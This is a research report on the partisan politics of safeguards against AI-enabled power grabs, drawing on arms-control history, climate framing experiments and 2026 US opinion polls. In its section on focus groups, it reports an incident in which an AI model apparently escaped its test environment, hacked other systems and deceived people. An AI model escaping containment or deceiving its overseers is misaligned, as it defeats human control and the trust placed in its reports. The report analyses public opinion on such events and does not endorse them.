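| | No treaty | Treaty, rival complies | Treaty, rival cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | 1.444 | 1.633 | 1.425 |
| Dove | 1.194 | 1.333 | 1.200 |

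A hawk prefers the treaty only if the rival complies, so when a hawk signs it, a senator with no access to intelligence can infer that the rival is probably trustworthy. The senator can't infer this when a dove signs, because she wants to spend less and would prefer the treaty whether or not the rival complies.

Mattes and Weeks (2019), in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, tested whether voters respond this way. They told Americans about an imaginary president in 2027 and randomly varied his party and whether he was known as a hawk or a dove. In the scenario, relations with China were tense, especially in the Arctic. Half the participants read that he withdrew troops and cancelled military exercises there, and the other half read that he changed nothing.

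In a representative sample of 1,200 people, making the peaceful gesture raised disapproval by 35 percentage points if the president was a dove and by 12 if he was a hawk (Mattes and Weeks 2018). Participants were more confident that the gesture served the national interest when a hawk made it, and saw him as more moderate. They then learned how China had responded. If China took advantage of the gesture, both presidents lost approval, but the dove lost more. If it responded in a friendly way, the hawk became more popular than if he had done nothing, but the dove was still less popular.

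So even the hawk took a risk, and gained only if the policy worked. A politician considering breaking with their own side on another issue may face a similar choice, because the political harm comes immediately and the benefit depends on later events.

The experiment also told participants what kind of leader they were judging, whereas in real life they might have to guess from the president's party. Kertzer, Deborah Brooks and Stephen Brooks ran two national survey experiments for *Do Partisan Types Stop at the Water's Edge?* (2021) and found that Americans' stereotypes of the parties were generally weaker and less distinct in foreign affairs, though they varied by issue. A Republican who supports arms control may therefore surprise people less than Mattes and Weeks's hawk did, unless he already has a hawkish reputation like Nixon's or Reagan's.

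### What doves have to pay

A dovish president can still get a treaty through the Senate by winning over a hawkish senator who knows the subject. Kreps and her co-authors argue that the senator's endorsement is informative even when everyone knows the president made concessions to get it, because a hawk would demand larger concessions for a dangerous treaty than for a safe one. Barack Obama won approval for the New START treaty with Russia in 2010 by agreeing to a major modernisation of American nuclear weapons. Jimmy Carter came close to a similar bargain over an earlier treaty, but then a series of crises made the Soviet Union look less trustworthy.

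In Senate votes on arms treaties, Democratic presidents have had a harder time than Republican presidents winning Republican support. The figures cover only senators who voted.

| Treaty and year of vote | President who signed it | Democrats in favour | Republicans in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban, 1963 | Kennedy (Democrat) | 83% | 76% |
| INF, 1988 | Reagan (Republican) | 98% | 91% |
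| Comprehensive Test Ban, 1999 | Clinton (Democrat) | 100% | 7% |
| Moscow Treaty, 2003 | George W. Bush (Republican) | 100% | 100% |
| New START, 2010 | Obama (Democrat) | 100% | 33% |

Republican senators backed Bush's treaty unanimously less than four years after rejecting Clinton's, so they were not simply turning against arms control over time. But the treaties also differed in content, and some senators may have opposed Clinton's and Obama's on the merits. Kreps and colleagues note that real hawkishness and a wish to deny the president a victory produce the same votes in their model, so it is impossible to tell the two motives apart from the voting record. In either case, polarization means a president has to give up more to win an endorsement, and may decide not to.

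One problem with waiting for a hawk to take up the cause is that hawks seldom want to. Goldfien points out that their reluctance is what makes them believable. He also argues that the hawk's advantage matters mainly where voters can remove a leader. Gorbachev was a dove, but he didn't have to win an election, so he could make bold offers that helped Reagan reach an agreement.

### The limits of quiet agreement

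The parties agree on foreign policy more often than their fights over treaties suggest. The Social Science Research Council published a count of 177 important foreign policy votes in Congress on which presidents had taken a clear position. Majorities of both parties backed the president on 38% of these votes and opposed him on 21%. The parties took opposite sides on the other 41%. Specialists like Nunn and Lugar can often settle foreign policy questions while most voters aren't paying attention to them.

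But voters who aren't paying attention also do little to protect an agreement once politicians turn against it. Just before the New START vote, a majority of Americans supported the treaty, but 83% had heard little or nothing about it. Republican senators could oppose it without much fear of the public, and supporting it could be riskier. Lugar voted for it, and in 2012 he lost his party's primary to a challenger who attacked him for, among other things, working with Obama.

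The Freeze had the opposite problem, with plenty of public support but too few allies in the president's party. Two cases cannot establish that a campaign needs insiders before it needs public support. The Freeze and Nunn-Lugar also differed in their methods, what they would have cost, whether the Soviet Union was still a powerful rival, and whether they required the president to give up something he wanted. The nuclear power case is no easier to interpret, because energy prices, party leaders' positions and concern about the climate all changed within a few years.

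The difference between Nunn-Lugar and the Freeze that matters most for AI-enabled power grabs is whether the measure restricted the president. Senators could agree on Nunn-Lugar partly because it restricted nobody in Washington. A rule about whose orders military AI systems may obey would restrict the president directly, as the Freeze would have done. Two respected senators might get such a rule passed with little public attention, but if a later president wanted to ignore it, they would need voters in the president's own party who knew about the rule and cared about keeping it.

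## What a change of wording can and cannot do

A campaigner who wants to reach voters in the president's own party may have no famous hawk to speak for her, but she can always choose her words. Researchers call this framing. *More than scientists*, a study of climate messages, defines it as emphasizing particular aspects of an issue to encourage a particular interpretation.

Someone warning about AI-enabled power grabs could relabel the problem, for instance by saying "power concentration" instead of "power grab". She could appeal to different values, such as loyalty to the constitution or fairness to people without power. Or she could propose a different remedy, such as a limit on the president's use of military AI instead of a new federal regulator. Only a different remedy changes the policy she is proposing, and some of her allies may not want the new one.

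The evidence on labels is thin. *The effects of a temporal framing manipulation on environmentalism* mentions findings that conservatives are more likely to deny "global warming" than "climate change", while liberals worry about both, but it also mentions contrary evidence. Even if the difference is real, it may not last once the issue is politically contested, because opponents can attach their own meaning to any label that becomes popular.

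### Appealing to the audience's values

Moral reframing means arguing for a position from values the audience already holds. Conservatives tend to give more weight than liberals to loyalty, authority and purity, which psychologists call the binding values. Environmental campaigners usually talk about harm. If they talked about purity instead, more conservatives might listen.

Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer published the best-known test of this idea in 2013. According to the method quoted in *Replication of The moral roots of environmental attitudes*, some participants read an environmental message in the language of harm, others read one in the language of purity, and a control group read about the history of neckties. Everyone then reported their emotions, including disgust, and answered questions about the environment, environmental laws and global warming. The purity message largely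 eliminated the difference between liberals' and conservatives' attitudes.

Feinberg later applied the method to criticism of politicians, which is closer to a warning about power grabs. For *Morally Reframed Arguments Can Affect Support for Political Candidates*, he and Jan Voelkel showed people messages against Donald Trump during the 2016 election campaign. Conservatives supported Trump less after reading an attack based on loyalty than after reading one based on fairness. In a second study, an attack on Hillary Clinton lowered liberals' support for her more when it was based on fairness. Partisans can apparently accept criticism of their own candidate if it appeals to something they care about, at least during a short experiment.

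Attempts to repeat the environmental results have mostly failed. In *Do Environmental Messages Emphasising Binding Morals Promote Conservatives' Pro-Environmentalism?*, Kim and colleagues (2023) wrote separate messages about loyalty, authority and purity, and checked with 96 people that each conveyed the intended value. They then tested the messages on 705 American adults, following a plan they had registered in advance so that they could not choose a flattering analysis afterwards. They found no evidence that the messages brought liberals and conservatives closer together.

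*The limits of moral framing in promoting pro-environmentalism* (Voit, Twardawski and Fischer, 2026) reports two studies that repeated a 2016 experiment, *Red, white, and blue enough to be green*. In both, appeals to conservative values failed to bridge the political divide in environmental attitudes or stated intentions. A replication with 699 Turkish speakers, *Moral Framing Effects on Environmental Attitudes* (2025), partly succeeded. Researchers also failed to replicate a related finding that conservatives respond better when a message compares the present with a cleaner past instead of a worse future.

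The largest test, *A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026), is more favourable. It compared 17 ways of encouraging climate advocacy among 31,324 Americans. Feinberg and Willer helped design one that described America's landscapes as sacred and pollution as a stain on them, then asked people to write about whether those places should be kept pure. Among Republicans, it raised financial advocacy by 7 points on a 100-point scale (95% range 2 to 11). Financial advocacy meant giving real money to environmental organisations and promising to leave banks that fund fossil fuels. Most other approaches had little effect on Republicans.

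Another message in the same study presented protecting the environment as patriotic. Among participants of all parties, it raised the odds of writing a letter to a member of Congress by 27%. Since 41% of the control group wrote one, this implies an increase to about 47%. Participants wrote real letters, which the researchers delivered.

Goldwert and colleagues compared each approach with no message at all, so the study does not establish that purity or patriotism caused the effect. The writing exercise may have helped, or any good message about national parks might have worked as well. They also tested 17 approaches against several outcomes in each party, and with that many comparisons a few will look effective by chance. Taken with the failed replications, the result suggests that moral reframing sometimes moves conservatives a little, but it is not a dependable way to close a partisan gap.

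### Attaching a different remedy

Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, argued that dislike of the proposed remedies explains part of Republicans' scepticism about climate science. In one experiment, participants read that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees this century, then evaluated either regulation, such as a tax on carbon emissions, or a free-market policy based on green technology. Duke University's *Denying Problems When We Don’t Like the Solutions* (2014) reports that only 22% of the Republicans who read about regulation believed temperatures would rise at least that much, compared with 55% of those who read about the free-market policy. The choice of policy did not affect Democrats' answers.

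Liberals reacted the same way when they disliked the remedy. In an experiment about violent home break-ins, people who favoured gun control were more likely to play down the frequency of break-ins when the proposed solution was looser gun laws.

The 33-point difference among Republicans is probably too large to expect elsewhere. Each experiment had between 120 and 188 participants from both parties combined. If 30 Republicans read each version, the 95% range for the difference would run from about 10 to 56 points. Another reason for caution is that Republicans support some climate policies despite doubting the science.

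A much larger experiment, reported in *Geoengineering and Climate Change Polarization* (Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues, 2015), found a smaller and more complicated effect among 1,500 people in the United States and 1,500 in England. Participants first read one of three news stories. In one, scientists called for stricter limits on emissions. In another, scientists called for investment in geoengineering, meaning large-scale technology to counteract warming, such as machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. A control group read about a town making property developers pay for traffic lights. Everyone then read the same article, assembled from real scientific papers, which reported that carbon dioxide would stay in the atmosphere longer than scientists had thought.

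The researchers measured people's values instead of their party. People who favour hierarchy and individual freedom are usually sceptical about climate change, while those who favour equality and community are usually worried about it. The two groups disagreed less about whether the scientific article was sound when they had read about geoengineering rather than emission limits. The sceptical group rated the article 0.17 points higher on the study's standardised scale, and the worried group rated it 0.20 points lower.

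Reading about geoengineering did not reduce polarization compared with the control story, which was about traffic lights. The groups were about as far apart after either one. In the American sample, the story about emission limits pushed them further apart than the control story did. So a remedy that offends one side can widen a divide, and a more congenial remedy may avoid that damage without reducing the existing disagreement. The choice of remedy also made no significant difference to how far apart the groups were on the risks of climate change itself, which campaigners would care about most.

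Both groups moved towards the middle, so the congenial remedy made half the audience less inclined to believe sound evidence. Kahan and colleagues defend this because they wanted people with different values to consider the evidence with an open mind, not to push everyone towards one conclusion. An advocate trying to build support might disagree.

Rewording a warning can also raise a question of honesty. The geoengineering story presented the technology as a more effective alternative to stricter emission limits. Skuce (2015), in *Does providing information on geoengineering reduce climate polarization?*, objects that this misrepresented what experts think. If so, the experiment shows how people react to an attractive remedy that scientists weren't recommending. An advocate who told conservatives that free competition alone would prevent AI-enabled power grabs could face the same objection.

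### When new reasons make no difference

Advocates can also keep the policy and change the reason they give for it. Bernauer and McGrath (2016) tested this approach in *Simple re-framing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy*. In two experiments with 1,664 Americans in total, participants read a case for climate policy based on the risks of warming, economic benefits, stronger communities or better health. The researchers then measured participants' support for government policy and their willingness to change their own behaviour and to act as environmentally minded citizens.

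No reason worked significantly better than the others on any measure, either overall or among sceptics. Some estimated effects on sceptics' support for policy were fairly large but negative, so the new reasons may have made sceptics less supportive. The researchers had copied some of the wording from an earlier study with better results, so clumsy writing is a less likely explanation.

Bernauer and McGrath suggest that people in climate experiments have already heard years of competing claims, so one more paragraph is unlikely to change their minds. They add that people who know little about the subject, or have weak opinions about it, may be an exception. Most voters probably fit that description on AI and concentrated power. Wording, including the opponents' wording, may therefore matter more now than it will after a decade of argument.

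They also advise campaigners to keep the danger itself as their main argument. Public attention is limited, so talking about green jobs leaves less time for climate risk. Similarly, a campaign that promoted competition between AI companies as good for consumers might win some supporters without explaining why a power grab is dangerous. Those supporters would have little reason to object if a president later proposed to run the cheapest system himself.

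### How long the effects last

Most framing experiments measure opinions within minutes of exposure to a message. In *Time and skeptical opinion content erode the effects of science coverage*, Nyhan, Porter and Wood (2022) surveyed people in four rounds, and 2,898 Americans completed the last one. They tested science reporting, which is not quite the same as a change of wording, but their results are relevant to any message that a campaign hopes will last.

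MPR News' *Factual climate change reporting can influence Americans positively, but not for long* (2022) describes a study in which some participants read accurate articles about climate science in the first round. This made their beliefs more accurate and them more likely to want the government to act. In the next two rounds, the researchers showed people randomly chosen articles, including more science reporting, opinion pieces that cast doubt on the science, and stories about the dispute between the parties.

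The benefits of the first article faded with time. Reading the sceptical opinion pieces practically eliminated them, according to Porter in GW Today's *Study*. Stories about the political dispute, which reminded readers of the parties' positions, did not have that effect.

Most effects in Coppock's experiments lasted at least 10 days, which is a little more encouraging. But both sets of results imply that a campaign has to repeat its message, and that a message tested without opposition will look stronger than it is. The purity message's effects have not been shown to last. Goldwert and colleagues contacted their participants again after two weeks, but only 25% replied, which was too few to tell.

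### Advertising to Republicans

The best evidence from outside a survey comes from a month of online advertising in the summer of 2019, described in The Journalist's Resource. Matthew Goldberg and colleagues at Yale tested climate videos in two competitive congressional districts, one near St. Louis and one near Atlanta. They randomly chose which zip codes would receive the videos, and people there saw about seven of them on average. The researchers then surveyed 1,600 people, half of them from areas that had received the videos.

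| Belief | Republicans, without and with videos | Democrats, without and with videos | Partisan gap, without and with videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global warming is real | 33%, 40% | 87%, 93% | 54, 53 points |
| Humans are causing it | 19%, 29% | 76%, 85% | 57, 56 points |

The largest difference was in the share of Republicans who thought warming would harm future generations, which was 41% in the areas with videos and 25% elsewhere. These are big effects for advertising that people scroll past. But if the 540 Republicans in the survey were split evenly, chance could easily produce a difference of up to about 8 points, and assigning videos to whole zip codes instead of individuals widens that margin. The 7-point difference on whether warming is real could therefore be due to chance, though chance is a less likely explanation for the 16-point difference.

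The videos barely changed the partisan gap, because Democrats responded too. This is a good result for a campaign that needs a majority to pass a law, since both parties moved in its direction. But opinion would still split along party lines, so the result falls short if the aim is to make the issue less partisan.

Goldberg's experiment also cannot separate the effect of the words from the effect of the people who spoke them. One video featured a retired Air Force general who talked about military bases at risk from rising seas. Others featured an evangelical scientist, a former Republican congressman and the Republican head of a think tank. A liberal professor reading the general's script might have persuaded nobody. The researchers did not measure how long the effects lasted or try the videos in heavily Republican districts.

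### What focus groups made of warnings about AI

In the summer of 2026, the research firm Engagious tested warnings about AI on conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. It used dial tests, in which participants adjust a dial as they listen so that researchers can see which parts of a message they like. Engagious has run these tests online since 2020, which lets it put people from different parts of the country in the same group.

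Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on two rounds of tests, held on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August. The first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, to make catastrophic risks believable. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives with a real event. An OpenAI model had escaped from its closed test environment, hacked others and engaged in deception. The incident took its name from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Most participants had not heard about it, and many were horrified. The firm concluded that the following order of argument worked with men and women of both ideologies:

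1. Problems that people already see, such as lost jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanisation and the loss of privacy.
2. The Hugging Face incident, as a sign of what is coming.
3. Future dangers, including people causing catastrophes with AI, people using AI to gain control over others, and AI threatening humans by itself.
4. Specific policies, on the grounds that AI companies are not taking safety seriously.

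The six policies would require the Department of Energy to test AI systems, and companies to report worrying incidents and be able to switch off their AI in a crisis. They would also tighten export controls on AI chips, let states pass safety laws if Congress did not, and give citizens more say over data centres. Even in the first round, participants supported these policies whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. So advocates may not need to convince voters of the most extreme dangers before asking them to support a safeguard.

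Conservatives preferred specific measures to the idea of "more regulation" because they distrusted bureaucracy. This is what solution aversion would predict. But some liberals were also suspicious, worrying that companies would ignore the rules or that the government would enforce them badly. "Who's regulating the regulators?" one woman asked. A warning about concentrated power might appeal to both kinds of distrust, though Engagious did not test this separately.

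Engagious included the danger of people using AI to gain control over others in the script as one of three future dangers, but it reports no separate reaction to it, so participants' views on it are unclear. The Hugging Face story is also weak support for that warning, because it concerns AI that escaped its owner's control, whereas a power grab could involve AI that obeys its owner perfectly. None of the six policies would directly limit the orders that a president or company executive could give to an AI system. A proposal to do that might divide the groups more than incident reports did.

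Engagious does not name a sponsor, so readers cannot tell whether the funder had an interest in the result. The firm also does not report scores or the number of participants.

The tests had no control group, so they cannot show how much the script changed anyone's mind. Participants who sounded worried at the end might have been worried at the start, or might have become worried after an hour of talking about AI in any terms. Comparing the two rounds does not solve this, because the scripts differed in several ways. The second script added the Hugging Face story, acknowledged that the risks sounded like science fiction, and replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanising. Any of these might explain the better reception. Engagious also does not report trying the same arguments in a different order, so the recommended order is a reasonable guess.

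The firm also tested an optimistic script about AI and found that participants disbelieved many of its promises about health, food and the economy. This is weak evidence about how the warnings would fare against real opponents, who would probably write a better script.

### Randomised tests of messages about AI

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* tested the worry that warnings about human extinction would distract people from existing problems, such as biased systems. In three preregistered experiments with 10,800 participants, reading about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophes without making them less concerned about present harms. Advocates can therefore probably mention a distant danger without losing people's attention to nearer ones.

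Distant dangers are not a good place to start. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI risk communication for public mobilization* tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Messages about existential risk came last in every demographic group. This fits Engagious's advice to begin with familiar problems. But a message can score well because people already believe it, so a high score does not show that it will persuade anyone.

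Advocates may also have to explain what AI is before they can explain who might misuse it. Earlier research for the FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) had found that the public did not have a good understanding of AI or how it works. The institute therefore ran a pilot survey of 250 people to find a definition it could use consistently in its experiments. Someone who is unsure what an AI system does is unlikely to understand a warning that it could be secretly loyal to an executive.

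A limited search found no randomised test of messages about AI and concentrated power. The climate experiments are a useful guide to designing one. It would compare messages that appeal to different values or propose different remedies with a neutral message about the same danger, rather than with an unrelated article. Some participants would also hear the other side's reply, and the researchers would question everyone again some weeks later. To learn whether the warning sounds like an attack on one party, they could vary whether the example featured a Democratic president, a Republican president or a company executive.

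It would also need to be large, because the outcome that matters is the partisan gap. Suppose researchers compare two wordings, about half of each party supports a proposed law, and they want an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point change in the gap at the usual 95% level. There are four groups, one for each combination of party and wording. With n people in each group, the standard error of the change is

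√(4 × 0.25 / n) = 1 / √n

To detect a change of 0.05, the standard error must be at most about 0.05 / 2.8, or 0.018. (The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the 95% level, and 0.84, for an 80% chance of detecting the change.) Each group then needs about 3,100 people, and the whole experiment about 12,500. Detecting a 5-point change within one party would take a quarter as many people, but it would not show whether the other party had also moved.

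## How far AI divides American parties in 2026

Democratic and Republican voters want broadly similar things from AI policy, but they disagree about the people who would carry it out. *Trump and AI* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September, found that 80% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans put safety ahead of innovation. But only 4% of Democrats approved of Donald Trump's handling of AI policy, compared with 40% of Republicans. The gap in disapproval was wider, at 86% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans.

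The survey lists no sponsor. Its question about goals is also easy to agree on, since few people will say safety comes second.

Republicans were much less sure of Trump on AI than in general. In the same survey, 77% of them approved of his job performance, almost twice the share who approved of his AI policy, and 42% had no opinion on that policy. When asked what Trump prioritised, 42% of Republicans said innovation and 28% said safety. Since 73% wanted safety first, at least 15% must have wanted safety first while believing that Trump preferred innovation (73 + 42 − 100). Many other Republicans don't yet know what his position is.

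### Rules for AI

The AI Policy Institute, a think tank concerned about the dangers of advanced AI, checked whether support for regulation depends on how a pollster asks. Its report *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) presents a June survey of 1,007 likely voters that described federal oversight in eight ways. Support ranged from 59% for testing the most capable models for national security risks to 78% for mandatory standards when the alternative was no regulation.

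The wording also affected which party was more supportive. Republicans were 9 points more likely than Democrats to support testing for national security, while Democrats were 6 points more likely to want the government to lead on safety standards. In each party, 72% supported mandatory safety tests before a model's release. The widest gap between the parties on any policy in the survey was 11 points, on export controls.

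Some of the questions were worded in a way that favoured regulation. One described mandatory standards as a way to stop people from making biological weapons with AI and to stop AI from escaping human control, while the alternative put all the responsibility for illegal activity on users. Other questions asked people whether they agreed with a statement, such as one saying that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch, and people tend to agree with statements in surveys. The high totals are therefore weaker evidence of support for regulation than they seem, though leading questions would not necessarily hide a difference between the parties.

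The institute calls the partisan differences "negligible", which is a little too strong for a sample with about 340 Republicans. If the sample had a similar number of Democrats, chance alone could shift the measured gap by about 6 points in either direction, so a measured gap of 5 points could mean a true gap of zero or 11.

Two other pollsters found wider gaps. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asks people whether the government is doing too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives results for June and July. Navigator Research, a polling project aligned with the Democrats, asked in October whether people wanted more regulation or less, and reported the answers in *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

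| Position | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI models should go through a formal review before release (AI Policy Institute) | 64% | 66% | 2 points |
| The most powerful AI should have an off switch (AI Policy Institute) | 88% | 83% | 5 points |
| Mandatory standards are better than no regulation (AI Policy Institute) | 82% | 77% | 5 points |
| There should be more regulation of AI (Navigator Research) | 74% | 61% | 13 points |
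| The government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 80% | 58% | 22 points |

These gaps probably differ partly because some questions imply criticism of the present government. Saying in 2026 that the government has done too little means criticising the Trump administration, which Democrats do more readily than Republicans, while someone can want an off switch without criticising anybody. The samples may matter too, because Annenberg recruits its panel randomly, whereas the AI Policy Institute used people who had signed up to take surveys online. A majority of each party took the same side on every question in the table.

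### Whether the parties are moving apart

The oldest comparable figures come from *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed about 500 elected county, city and township officials in 2022 and about 500 in 2023. Support for regulating AI rose from 75% to 84% among Democrats and from 43% to 68% among Republicans, so the gap fell from 32 points to 16. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, and many more people were paying attention to AI by the second. Officials from both parties expected mostly similar harms and benefits, but differed more over what the government should do.

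The public's answers to Annenberg's question changed little during 2026. The share saying the government had done too little rose from 77% to 80% among Democrats and from 53% to 58% among Republicans between the February-March and June-July surveys. Both increases are small enough to be due to chance.

Polls on the speed of AI development are less reassuring. In a YouGov (2026) poll for The Economist at the end of May, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In late September, the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC asked 2,140 adults a very similar question, and *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans gave that answer. The gap had grown from 5 points to 22, though the overall share worried about the pace seems to have changed little.

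This is what early partisan sorting would look like. Trump gave Republicans a clear cue between the two polls. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) describes him attacking "doomers" online in mid-September as warnings about AI spread. But two polls by different companies are weak evidence of a trend, because the companies recruit participants and word questions differently. In Navigator's October poll, 61% of Republicans still wanted more regulation. Perhaps some Republicans have stopped worrying about the pace but still want rules. Annenberg could settle whether there is a trend by asking its question again, since it interviews mostly the same people each time.

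Annenberg's interviews also suggest that many of these opinions are loosely held. In surveys four months apart, about 1,100 people answered the same question about AI's effect on the country over the next ten years, and the correlation between their answers was 0.64. For data centres in people's own area, it was 0.55. In the older American panel on abortion, the correlation was 0.59 after 15 years. The questions and scales differ, so the comparison is rough, but people who change their answers this easily should be easier for party leaders to move.

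### Data centres

Opposition to data centres has risen quickly in both parties, even though the president wants to build more of them. Between its two surveys, Annenberg found that the share of people who opposed new ones in their area rose from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans. In September, UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026), from the University of Massachusetts Amherst, put opposition at 76% among Democrats and 52% among Republicans. Even among the strongest supporters of Trump's movement, more people opposed a local data centre than supported one.

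Voters who dislike data centres may not be worried about AI itself, let alone about who controls it. When the university asked people to explain their views in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment or natural resources, 15% mentioned land use or local disruption, and only 13% mentioned a general distrust of AI and the industry. Engagious recommends opening with problems that people already see, including data centres. That may get people in both parties to listen, but those worried about their water supply would still need a reason to care about concentrated power.

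People's answers also depend heavily on the alternative offered. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 57% of voters preferred banning local data centres to allowing them with no AI rules. When the alternative was data centres with safety, security and worker protections, support for the ban fell to 38%.

### When the question names a politician

The partisan gap was also much wider when Annenberg's February and March survey asked people to judge politicians. It asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democrat who lost to Trump in 2024, would have done a better or worse job than him in eight policy areas. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans thought she would have done better on AI regulation. That 65-point gap compares with 24 points on whether the government had done too little.

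Yet the 65-point gap on AI regulation was the smallest in any of the eight areas, compared with 75 or 76 points on immigration, inflation and the economy. In each party, 22% of people said that Harris would have handled AI regulation about the same as Trump, while only 6% or 7% said so about immigration. AI divided the parties less than other issues did, even on a question that encouraged people to back their own side.

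Neither *Trump and AI* nor the Annenberg survey shows that mentioning Trump changes what people want from AI policy. Whether a president has done well is a different question from whether AI needs rules. Research on party cues gives good reason to expect that mentioning him would matter, but only an experiment could show that it does.

Party also affects how much people trust the government to regulate AI. Mahoning Matters describes two Pew surveys. In one, similar shares of Republicans (11%) and Democrats (10%) were more excited than concerned about AI. In the other, from March 2025, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats had at least some trust in the United States to regulate AI effectively. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that by February 2026 Democrats had less confidence than Republicans in the government as a regulator,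 whereas Republicans had previously had less. Much as with the CDC, some people's trust seems to depend on who is in charge.

Democrats are keener on regulation than Republicans but trust the regulator less, so a body independent of the president might appeal to them, and perhaps to Republicans who expect to be out of power one day. In Navigator's poll, 48% of Americans chose independent experts outside government and the industry among the three groups they would most trust to regulate AI, compared with 33% who chose a new federal agency and 21% who chose AI companies.

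### Companies and China

Opinions of AI companies have also become more partisan, though far less so than opinions of the president. The Axios Harris Poll 100 scores the reputations of well-known companies. In 2024, OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats. The Washington Times (2026) reports that this gap had grown to 12 points by 2026, and that Nvidia, Meta and X had also become relatively more popular with Republicans. Anthropic was the exception, with only 1 point between its scores among Republicans and Democrats in its first year in the poll.

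The scores the newspaper reports show that the parties have moved apart on several AI companies. Its conclusion that Democrats now have almost no favourable view of AI companies goes too far, since 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive in the past year. But Democrats and Republicans may now react differently to an example that features OpenAI, which they probably would not have done in 2024.

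The evidence that China divides the parties is thinner. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) quotes the finding of a September Politico poll that many Americans, particularly Trump's voters, want to keep a lead over China and other countries. In that poll, 63% of people thought there was a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they were split on whether to slow down if it meant falling behind. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that Republicans in the AP-NORC poll were also more likely than Democrats to call competition with countries like China highly important. Similar shares of the two parties wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control.

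A Fox News poll in December 2025 asked registered voters whether to develop AI carefully or to develop it rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose caution, including a majority of Republicans, although Republicans were more willing than Democrats to press ahead (Balara 2025). Politico's question was harder because it said caution might mean falling behind. Mentioning China may therefore matter less than telling people that a safeguard would let China win, and none of these results shows that mentioning China turns Republicans against caution.

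### Which party voters trust on AI

Issue ownership is the public's belief that one party handles an issue better than the other. If voters came to think of AI as a Democratic issue, a warning about it might sound Democratic no matter who gave it. Pollsters in 2026 disagreed about which party voters thought would handle AI better.

| Poll | Trust Democrats more | Trust Republicans more |
|---|---|---|
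| Fox News, April | 51% | 46% |
| New York Times/Siena, September | 40% | 42% |
| Associated Press-NORC, late September | 23% | 21% |
| Quinnipiac University, late September | 42% | 29% |

The figures come from Fox News (2026), Rothschild, Labow and Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026). Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* found that Democrats had a "significant advantage" on the issue, based on a mid-September survey that the company paid for itself.

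The polls differ partly because they offered people different answers. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% said they trusted neither party to do a good job, and almost 20% trusted both equally. In the Fox News poll, only 3% had no preference. Pushing people to pick a party can exaggerate how much more they trust one party than the other on the issue.

That does not explain why Democrats were 13 points ahead in one September poll and 2 points behind, within the margin of error, in another. The polls' overall ratings of the parties don't explain it either. The New York Times and Siena also found Democrats ahead on the economy, immigration and every other issue they asked about, but not on AI. In Quinnipiac's poll, AI was a better issue for Democrats than either the economy or immigration. The most cautious conclusion is that neither party has an established advantage on AI yet. Even among party supporters,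 Ortutay and Sanders report, only about half thought their own party was better on AI, and about three in ten trusted neither.

This could change soon, because politicians have more reason to compete over AI than they did a year ago. In December 2025, 7% of Americans in Navigator's polling named AI among the five issues they most wanted the president and Congress to deal with. By October 2026 the figure was 21%, still far behind the cost of living at 61%.

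### Polls about concentrated power

Polls on AI safety do not show how people would react to a warning about AI-enabled power grabs. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes a little closer, because it asked Americans which worried them more, humans using AI to harm humanity (52%) or AI agents doing harm by themselves (33%). In the same poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Many people may therefore be open to the idea that the danger comes from whoever controls the AI. But "humans" could mean terrorists, criminals, foreign governments or the president, and Democrats and Republicans may have had different people in mind.

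In February, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, asked 1,004 likely voters directly about concentration. Its *New Poll* (2026) reports that 69% wanted to prevent AI monopolies and share the benefits broadly, while 16% chose the alternative, that concentration is natural and policy should not punish companies for their size.

This result is weak evidence of support for any actual policy. The first option combined the popular goal of shared benefits with opposition to monopolies, and mentioned no trade-offs. The institute also had an interest in the answer because it was promoting the principles it was testing. On another question in the survey, 89% of Harris voters and 73% of Trump voters chose an even larger package of human control, limits on concentrated power, protection for children, privacy and company accountability, but nobody can tell which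 part of it they liked.

None of these polls included a question about whose orders a military or government AI system should obey, so the small partisan gaps on safety don't guarantee a small gap on power grabs. That gap could be larger because the person who might have to accept limits is easier to identify.

### The Senate's vote on state laws

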